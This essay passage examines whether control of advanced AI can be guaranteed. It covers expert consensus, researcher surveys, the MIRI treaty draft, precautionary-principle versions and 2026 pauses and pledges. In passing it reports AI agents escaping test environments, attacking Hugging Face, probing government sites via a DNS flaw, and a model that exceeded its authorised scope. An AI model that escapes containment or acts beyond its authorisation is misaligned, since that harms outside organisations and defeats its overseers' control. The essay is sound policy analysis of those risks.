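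The difference between the two certificates matters because people can mistake a signed document for a promise about the future. The Nimrod aircraft that crashed in 2006 had a completed safety case and an independent adviser's support. For OpenAI's models, even a certificate about process is some way off because, as thezvi points out, none of the four evaluators is responsible for checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

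## Expert consensus as a test of control

If no auditor can certify that people will keep control of a capable AI, governments could let scientists decide as a group. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg covered it that day under the headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

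Russell's comment comes from the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The signatories it names include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. By 26 July 2026 the Statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters had shown 134,015, which is hard to reconcile with the later figure. The institute checks email addresses and removes duplicates, but members of the public can sign, so neither figure measures scientific opinion.

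The institute also polled Americans and reported that 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the present, unregulated course. Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figures don't support that, because someone who rejects the status quo may want light regulation or have no opinion on a race. In a March 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 69% favoured a conditional prohibition. These polls measure support for the prohibition, not the public support for building superintelligence that would be needed to lift it.

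### What the experts would have to agree on

Under the Statement's wording, scientists would have to agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which is a prediction. Engineers can agree that a reactor design shuts down safely and still doubt that a particular company will build it as drawn. The prediction about superintelligence would also have to cover the developer's staff, its security against theft and its willingness to stop, and computer scientists have no special expertise in most of these. It is also unsettled which systems the prediction would cover, because the Statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while under the press release's definition it only has to outperform them on most. A prohibition based on the press release's definition would take effect earlier.

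The choice of experts would affect the answer. Researchers who publish at AI conferences know how developers train neural networks, but few have written a safety case. Nuclear and aviation engineers know how to write safety cases but tend to know less about neural networks. Employees of AI companies have direct experience with the systems, but they have a financial interest in approval.

It is also unclear what share of experts must agree. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the chance of losing control of a proposed system at one in 10,000, and the other ten put it at 30%. The average estimate is then about 3%, roughly 300 times the majority's figure. Whether the minority should block the project depends on what they know. If those ten are the only ones who have examined the system's internal workings, a simple vote would give their evidence far too little weight.

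If a panel of experts have all read the same test report, they can all be wrong for the same reason, so a hundred of them may provide little more assurance than one. The panel's past record is some help, but not for very low risks. By the rule of three, outsiders would need about 30,000 comparable approvals without a failure to confirm that systems the panel approves fail at most once in 10,000 times. A consensus could therefore support a guarantee only if the experts cited evidence that would be convincing without their vote.

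### Objections to "until proven safe"

*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reproduces the most detailed objection, which came from the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball said he would not have commented on a plain call never to build superintelligence. He objected to the condition, which he summarized as "until proven safe", because he could not see how existing research could proceed under it. Scientists would struggle to agree that a technology is controllable if nobody may develop it far enough to study it. Ball also thought that any real version of the policy would require a global body with unchecked power.

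One of thezvi's readers objected that no technology, including the printing press and the car, had ever met the two conditions. That is largely true of public acceptance in advance, but regulators do require evidence before they approve an aircraft or a medicine. They set a standard and appoint an assessor, which the Statement does not do, and they don't wait for all scientists to agree.

The Statement's defenders reply that a declaration of aims doesn't have to contain the rules. The writer Scott Alexander argued that people first have to learn that others share their concern, and can then work out specific plans. He also asked why the global body Ball imagined would be worse than doing nothing. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to carry out. thezvi, who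 signed the Statement, doubts anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe and reads the condition as a demand to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The condition could be met on that reading, but someone would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Lawmakers must define the terms soon. Miotti reports in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced American legislation. Courts will need to know what such laws forbid and what would end the prohibition.

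### The agreement drafted at MIRI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned about superintelligence, has described how a prohibition might work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training an AI model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²². They estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, and specialised systems such as self-driving cars would be exempt. Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

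A limit on computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After four years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would match one that needs 81 times as much computation today. Their draft therefore also restricts research that advances general AI. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but necessary here.

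The draft describes in more detail than the Statement how a prohibition might end. Possible conditions include alignment research with a years-long record of solving problems, an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement, so the final decision would be political.

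Outsiders can check a record of solved problems, so it is a better condition than consensus alone. But Scher and colleagues also argue that far harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If so, success with weaker systems would not show that the methods work on these more capable ones. Scientists would face the same gap between test and use that testers face today, and some would reasonably refuse to join the consensus.

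Under the draft, alignment researchers could continue to study existing models, which answers part of Ball's objection. Scher and colleagues concede that the monitoring of chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they believe the present course is worse because it might leave a superintelligence under the control of perhaps one to ten people. They expect the halt could last decades and acknowledge that no government is ready to agree to it.

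### What researchers agree on now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio and backed by 29 national governments, synthesises research on general-purpose AI. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), designed as a companion to it, sets out which safety research is most needed. A committee of eight, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, wrote the first draft. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed it at a conference on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as researchers from Chinese universities. A second meeting in May 2026, with participants from 13 countries, produced an updated edition.

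In the 2025 edition, the contributors wrote that the science of trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". In the 2026 edition, they changed this to "does not adequately cover some severe risks". The later edition is specific about several methods that a guarantee might rely on.

| Subject | What the contributors wrote in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing | Current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour |
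| Worst cases | Established methods cannot give high-confidence assurances about a model's worst-case risks |
| Formal verification | Current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave |
| AI systems that oversee other AI systems | Nobody has verified that the overseers are themselves aligned |
| Loss of control | Assessing the risk is "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science" |

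The contributors were more reassuring about present systems. They cited the International AI Safety Report and wrote that evidence of AI's ability to undermine control is growing, but that AI is not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. They finished this text before the Hugging Face breach in July.

The Singapore documents define control as monitoring a system and "intervening where needed", which leaves open whether the intervention succeeds. This is weaker than a definition that requires people to be able to stop an agent that resists. The 2026 edition covers systems that may resist in a separate chapter, mostly as a list of unsolved problems. It suggests that debate between AI systems, a proposed oversight method, might not work for systems beyond human ability.

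Both editions handle dissent mainly by leaving out whatever the participants could not broadly accept. Neither records a vote or a minority opinion, though the second notes that contributors disagreed about which research to prioritise. The organisers also excluded AI policy from the scope. The documents therefore do not show that the contributors agree on how likely disaster is or on whether to prohibit anything.

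The documents are also less independent of one another than they may appear. Bengio helped steer both Singapore editions, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, which also found no guarantee that agents will obey. Russell signed the Statement, and Tegmark heads the institute that published it. The company employees among the contributors are more persuasive, because they helped write that current methods cannot assure safety even though their employers would benefit from the opposite finding.

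### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the breaches of 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

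The respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, which 1,489 people answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or more and 26% at 25% or more. The question covers AI disasters from any cause, so the answers do not measure loss of control specifically.

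One version of the question, used in an earlier round, asked specifically about disaster caused by human inability to control AI. The median answer was 10%, while the median for disaster from AI in general was 5%. These medians are inconsistent, because a disaster with one particular cause cannot be more probable than a disaster with any cause. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that this might have happened because different people answered the two versions and the medians fell near the boundary between 5% and 10%. Whatever the explanation, a doubling that arises this easily is a reason not to treat the figures as measurements.

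Wording has an even larger effect on dates. In the latest round, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect similar dates, and Portfolio reports that the authors could not fully explain the 56-year gap.

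### Who answers and who declines

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the previous round after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others who find the risk far-fetched also decline, the published estimates will be too high. Selection may also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about the field. AI Impacts thinks employees of frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws from.

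With a 10% response rate, such effects could matter a great deal. About 760 respondents put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, which is 51% of those who answered but only 4% of the addresses AI Impacts wrote to. The true share would be 4% if everyone who did not answer disagreed with them, and 96% if they all agreed. Both extremes are far-fetched, and the true share is probably much closer to 51%, but that is an assumption about people who never replied.

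A survey at a public event at Harvard suggests how much a survey's result can depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the discussion began. Their mean estimate was 50.5% and their median was between 40% and 60%, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, but the wording and answer format also differed and the surveys were more than two years apart, so selection does not explain the whole difference.

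Other studies cover less extreme outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which participants see the group's answers and can revise their own, so some of the agreement comes from the procedure. Assuming business as usual, the experts judged that within five years, 18 of the risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% if the 18 risks were independent, but it may be much lower because they overlap. For example, a single cyberattack could count under several headings.

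To find out whose predictions deserve trust, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for precise forecasts, which it later scores. In one 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. According to insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the institute asked in spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Bloomberg concluded from the evidence that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, that it probably won't, and that the odds are still worrying. Although scoring can identify people who are good at predicting the next benchmark result, it cannot test their forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened.

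### No guarantee does not mean likely disaster

Researchers largely agree that current methods cannot guarantee control of advanced AI, but they disagree widely about how likely a disaster is. The first finding is about what evidence exists, though headlines often merge it with the second. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 and someone who puts it at one in two can both accept the first finding, because neither can give a reason others could check for believing the risk is below a stated limit.

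Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran shutdown experiments with Rajamanoharan that found little evidence of a survival drive in current models. In an interview for Palisade Research, however, he put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and called that number absurdly high, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The two views are compatible because his forecast covers the whole technology, not just the models he tested. Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees, whom it found through its own contacts, are not a representative sample.

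Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). A median of 10% summarises what researchers believe. If it fell to 1% next year, that alone would not show that anyone had learned to control these systems.

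Experts can agree on practical measures without agreeing on how likely disaster is. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures rather than to an existential danger from AI. Even if he is right, the engineers still have to show that they have fixed the failures. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher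 could favour that policy while thinking disaster unlikely, because nobody can yet rule it out.

Scher and colleagues rely on the forecasts when they argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so a critic can attack their argument by disputing the 10%. The argument from the missing guarantee is harder to attack this way because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the odds, but it does require a further premise about who must supply the evidence before a developer goes ahead.

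## What the precautionary principle asks of developers

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about acting against serious harm before the science is certain. German officials developed the idea in the 1970s to deal with air pollution, and governments later applied it to chemicals, food and fisheries. Some versions only stop a government from using uncertainty to justify inaction, while others require anyone starting a risky activity to show first that it is safe. A developer of AI agents might only have to publish incident reports under the weaker versions, but the stronger ones could prevent it from training the agent at all.

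### Three versions of the principle

Governments adopted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the principle, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. They may still decline to act because a measure costs too much, and the principle does not specify who has to produce evidence.

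Scientists, lawyers and environmental campaigners wrote the much more demanding Wingspread Statement in January 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens to harm health or the environment, even if science has not fully established how the harm comes about. The proponent of the activity, not the public, bears the burden of proof. The people it might affect must take part in the decision, which must consider all the alternatives, including not going ahead.

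In February 2000 the European Commission published a communication on how the European Union should use the principle. Before officials act, a scientific evaluation should give reasonable grounds for concern that a product or activity could exceed the level of risk the Union accepts. The Commission called choosing that level a political responsibility. Officials should then take proportionate measures, which should rarely aim for zero risk, compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new data arrive. The Commission did not reverse the burden of proof in general, but noted that the law already does so for products such as medicines and pesticides.

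| | Rio (1992) | Wingspread (1998) | European Commission (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Serious or irreversible | Any threat to health or the environment | Effects that may exceed the accepted level of risk |
| Evidence | Less than full certainty; no minimum | A threat, even if its causes are partly unproven | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern |
| Measure | Cost-effective ones | Open, after a look at all alternatives | Proportionate and open to review |
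| Burden of proof | Not assigned | On the proponent | Case by case; on the producer where products need approval before sale |

These texts were written with pollution, pesticides and food in mind. Applying them to AI agents is an analogy, though a reasonable one for a harm that people might be unable to undo.

### From monitoring to not building

Suppose a company plans to train a model to run as an agent with internet access. The company has no evidence that this model will escape, but it knows that other agents have broken out of their test environments, and it has no sound basis for putting an upper limit on the chance that this one will too.

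Under Rio's version, the company cannot use the lack of proof that its agent is dangerous as a reason to put off precautions. A loss of control is by definition hard or impossible to reverse, so the company should take cost-effective measures against it. The obvious ones are disclosure and monitoring, which would mean keeping records of what the agent does, making sure that people follow up alerts, and reporting serious incidents to outsiders. The company would also have to halt a training run if that were cost-effective, but nobody can calculate this without an estimate of the risk.

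The Commission's version of the principle is consistent with limiting agents' autonomy. Laboratory results and the incidents of 2026 are reasonable grounds for concern, so a regulator could require an agent to work in an isolated environment, use only listed tools and wait for a person's approval before it spends money or contacts strangers. The regulator would make the company responsible for producing the missing evidence, then loosen or tighten the limits when that evidence came in. An agent that can write attack software would face many more restrictions than one that sorts invoices.

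Under the Wingspread version, the company would have to prove control before going ahead. The version does not specify how strong the proof must be, and the result depends almost entirely on that. Tests could meet a modest standard for a narrow agent. If the standard is guaranteed control of a capable agent in open-ended use, nothing yet meets it and the company may not build the agent. Placing the burden on developers and setting a standard they cannot yet meet therefore results in a ban, as the Statement on Superintelligence does for systems that outperform all humans.

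Regulators also have to decide when developers must provide the proof. A rule that required it only before a public release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release that model. If training a model or running it inside the company is already risky, developers have to provide the proof before that stage.

### Bengio's argument from uncertainty

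*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (Bengio, 2024) argues that, under so much uncertainty, rational decision-making leads to the precautionary principle for AI that would match or exceed human experts at almost every mental task. Bengio writes that companies are racing to build such systems, that nobody knows how to make them behave as their developers intend, and that some possible outcomes, such as human extinction, are permanent. People who see nothing to worry about therefore need very strong evidence, and he thinks their arguments fall far short of it.

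The argument depends heavily on irreversibility. Legislators usually learn from mistakes, closing a loophole after a company has used it. Bengio doubts that humanity could repeat this many times with an AI that finds loopholes better than any team of lawyers. Waiting for clearer signs is also risky, because laws and treaties take years or decades and nobody knows when such an AI will arrive. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a similar comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likening slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello to another tree.

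Bengio wrote that if all countries and companies could act as one, humanity could avoid any experiment with a non-trivial chance of producing an uncontrolled AI of this kind. Since they cannot, he recommends combining partial measures, including regulation, treaties and much more safety research. He counts any reduction in the chance of catastrophe as a win.

Some critics compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving would be infinite. An infinite loss would justify precautions against even an extremely unlikely danger. Bengio replied that the probability is not tiny, since the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%, and that losses need not be infinite to be unacceptable. Other critics dismiss the risk because nobody can quantify it reliably. He answered that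 such surveys are a useful signal but cannot determine policy alone.

These two replies are consistent if the survey only has to show that the risk is too large to ignore. But they do not determine how much benefit society should give up, or for how long.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make a narrower proposal in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked the following year. They rank systems by how much the AI model controls what the program does.

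| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Everything the program does |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
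| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, once it is running |

At the first four levels, developers control the code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A system that writes and runs its own code could cause security breaches its developers did not foresee, and might override the limits they set.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product descriptions, industry surveys and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They found that risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy. Autonomy can help or hurt efficiency, because an accurate agent saves time but an inaccurate one makes a chain of errors that people have to fix. They saw "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and recommended semi-autonomous systems that leave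 people some control.

In 1980, American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the error. In this case, people had both an independent source of information and the authority to overrule the machine.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help scientists understand human intelligence, offset human error and solve problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over an AI with general human-level ability.

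Their evidence does not quite support the claim that full autonomy has no benefit. They list several advantages that can grow with autonomy, so they would need to argue that the last step to full autonomy adds too little benefit to justify its risk. They cannot measure that tradeoff from a collection of published claims.

It is also unclear which systems they would rule out. Their table of levels classes a model that creates and runs new code as fully autonomous, which would include ordinary coding agents. But their text adds that the model must do so "beyond predefined constraints", which would exclude a coding agent in a sealed environment. That exclusion depends on the environment staying sealed. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be confined in July, but they escaped by writing code. A developer who promises to build only semi-autonomous agents therefore still needs evidence that the constraints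 hold.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

Suppose a year's delay in releasing a powerful agent costs society 1 unit, in medicines, income and other benefits that arrive late. Losing control of the agent would cost 1,000 units. If the chance of losing control is p₀ without the delay and p₁ with it, the delay pays when

1,000 × (p₀ − p₁) > 1

The delay therefore has to lower the risk by more than 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points.

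The value of a delay depends on how much it reduces the risk. Even if the risk is 10%, a year's delay is worthless if nobody uses the year to make the agent safer. If a year of research removes a twentieth of the risk, the delay is worth 5 units when the risk starts at 10% but only half a unit when it starts at 1%. The delay breaks even when the risk starts at 2%, and experts' estimates of the risk fall on both sides of that figure.

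The assumed loss matters just as much. If the loss is set at a million units, reducing the probability of losing control by 0.0001 percentage points is enough to justify the delay. If the loss is infinite, any reduction justifies any finite delay. This problem underlies the comparison with Pascal's wager.

Nobody knows p₀ or p₁, and nobody has measured how much risk a year of safety research removes. An analyst can assume a figure, but that assumption then determines the answer. People invoke precaution because the possible harm is enormous and the usual calculation lacks its most important input.

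### When to prepare for the worst case

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner asked when it is reasonable to set probabilities aside and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. Gardiner took three conditions for using it from the philosopher John Rawls and added a fourth:

1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
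2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option secures.
3. The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

The first condition holds for losing control of a highly capable agent, and the third holds if the consequences could include extinction. The second is more doubtful, because a patient with months to live will mind a great deal if a cancer drug arrives a year late, even though a healthy person may not. Experts disagree about the fourth. The July breach showed that agents can attack outside organisations against their instructions, but it did not show that agents could take power from humanity.

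An ordinary office agent does not meet Gardiner's conditions. The worst realistic outcome is a leaked file or lost money, which the company can weigh like other business risks. Gardiner's principle is therefore much narrower than Wingspread's.

Where Gardiner's conditions hold, they support something stronger than a delay. In the example, releasing the agent now could lead to a loss of 1,000 units. Waiting a year and then releasing it could lead to a loss of 1,001, because people might still lose control. A strict maximin rule would therefore favour releasing it now. The rule favours waiting only if waiting makes the disaster unrealistic, for example because the developer will not release the agent without convincing evidence of control. Gardiner's reasoning can therefore support a rule of "not until there is proof", or firm limits on what an agent can reach. The case for a fixed delay still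 depends on how much the delay lowers the probability of disaster, which nobody knows.

### Objections to the principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every course of action, because precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator that holds back a medicine to avoid side effects leaves patients untreated, so a rule against anything that might do harm would forbid both approving the medicine and withholding it. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

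The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related problem in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to require action, a critic can usually imagine a catastrophe that the action itself would cause. Delaying AI development, for example, might hold up a treatment that would have stopped a deadly pandemic.

These objections are strong against a version with no threshold for harm or evidence, and Wingspread comes close to that. They are much weaker against the Commission's version, which requires officials to compare the consequences of acting and not acting. Gardiner's fourth condition also excludes catastrophes that are merely imaginable. Sunstein accepted weak versions of the principle and proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for potential disasters to which nobody can assign a probability. So he and Gardiner both allow special caution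 about losing control of AI. But if delay has a realistic worst case that is just as bad, maximin gives no reason to choose delay.

Bengio responds to the concern about forgone benefits by arguing that a treatment that doubled life expectancy would be worth little if it carried a serious risk of everyone dying. He would accept finding a cure for cancer somewhat later. Most benefits would still be available after a delay, whereas extinction is irreversible. But people who die during the delay lose those benefits permanently, and a restriction meant to be temporary can last for decades. Bengio also notes that many who press for speed stand to profit from it, while everyone bears the risk. That is a good reason to check their arguments carefully, but it does not show that they are wrong.

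Less careful rivals are a harder problem, because they can cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose a company's agent carries a 2% risk of loss of control now and would carry 1% after another year of work. If the company waits, a rival has a one in five chance of releasing an agent first, and that agent would carry a 6% risk. The overall risk would then be 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%, so the company would give up a year's benefits without reducing the risk. If a common rule held back the rival too, the risk would fall to 1%, a reduction worth 10 units in the earlier example.

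An article from Fudan University describes one AI laboratory's version of this argument. A laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims, so the proposed pause would apply only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify it. This argument supports common rules, but developers can also use it to justify doing nothing while they wait for everyone else. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports that a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause did not change the industry's pace.

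Bengio argues that rival governments have a common interest in preventing an uncontrolled AI because the harm would cross borders. He suggests that controls built into advanced chips could help them verify compliance with a treaty. He admits that software is easy to hide and that much cheaper training methods could make the controls useless.

Max More, a philosopher who advocates technological progress, proposed an opposing rule, *The Proactionary Principle*, in 2004. He argued that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable and that people who want restrictions should bear the burden of proof. In his view, they should count the opportunities a restriction would destroy and consider restricting an activity only if the possible harm is both severe and significantly probable.

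More's rule and Wingspread's can lead to opposite decisions on the same evidence. If nobody can establish the probability of losing control of an agent, developers cannot prove that it is low enough and regulators cannot prove that it is too high, so whoever bears the burden of proof loses. More's rule is reasonable for failures that people can notice and repair, because they learn from using the technology, but much less reasonable for a failure that might leave nobody able to respond. People who want empirical evidence before restrictions share part of More's view. But even under his rule, the July breach justified restrictions on hacking tests, because the harm had already happened.

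### Pledges, pauses and a withheld release

Until 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a commitment similar to the Wingspread version. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports, the kind of affordable measures that Rio's version requires. But a developer that pauses only when it has a significant lead does not accept that it must prove control before continuing.

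OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported the second pause, in September. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), experimental models had used a flaw in the domain name system, the internet's address book, to reach outside services. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, with internet access blocked.

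These pauses come closest to the Commission's version of the principle. They were temporary, they followed clear grounds for concern, and the second ended with a specific new limit. But the Commission expected public authorities to choose the acceptable level of risk, while OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume. OpenAI also acted only after its agents had got out, despite earlier warnings.

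At the end of September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding it satisfied the Rio version of the principle and, as far as the release was concerned, the Commission's. Under the Wingspread version, OpenAI would have had to withhold even a model that passed the tests until it could show that the model would also behave well in use. Withholding the release did not stop OpenAI from developing a successor.

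### The White House accord and the scientists' letter

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Greek news site ekriti.gr reported that the accord was described as "morally binding" and that the companies agreed to safeguards meant to make models work as intended and to find and fix problems quickly. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*.

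The companies' promises cover monitoring and repair, which Rio's version would require. But Rio's principle applies to governments, and a government that relies on voluntary promises has done very little itself. The accord also does not meet the Commission's version, because no public authority has set an accepted level of risk or can enforce one. It is even further from meeting Wingspread's version, because the companies do not have to prove control before they train or release a model.

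Two weeks later, the Turkish site Tamindir, in *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı* (2026), relayed a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to limit what outside evaluators could do with the information they gathered. If the companies succeeded, they would weaken disclosure, the least demanding of the precautions. By contrast, CNA reported that the Trump administration had just lifted its block on American laboratories giving the UK AI Security Institute early access to models for safety tests.

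The scientists who wrote an open letter on 13 October considered voluntary commitments insufficient. The letter had 463 signatories, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. They made three demands:

- Organisations that develop, test or deploy models capable of cyberattacks should immediately adopt strong containment, and should at first keep such models air-gapped, which means isolated from outside networks.
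- An international body should set standards for safer ways to give the models more access, such as an internet connection, and keep a record of containment failures.
- Organisations should have to report failures to this body, which would eventually make them public.

The demands quoted in the dpa-AFX article are weaker than its headline, under which models should stay offline until they are "proven safe". Models would start out air-gapped and could get more access under agreed standards, without proof that they are safe in every respect. The signatories therefore shift the burden of proof for internet access, as the Wingspread version would, but not for building the model. Their plan to relax the isolation as methods improve is closer to the Commission's version.

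*Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If ordinary security measures would have prevented a break-in at modest cost, Rio's version of the principle already required them, regardless of one's views on superintelligence. Air-gapping a finished product costs much more, because an agent that books travel or repairs a live website is of little use offline.

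OpenAI had partly met the first demand before the scientists made it, by blocking internet access when it resumed training on 1 October. Governments have not created the international body. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters the bloc's existing AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to CNA.

### Amodei's call to slow down

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's capabilities enough for safety to keep up. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. Without the backing of the US and Chinese governments, Amodei's supporters could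 promise to slow down but could not make their rivals do the same.

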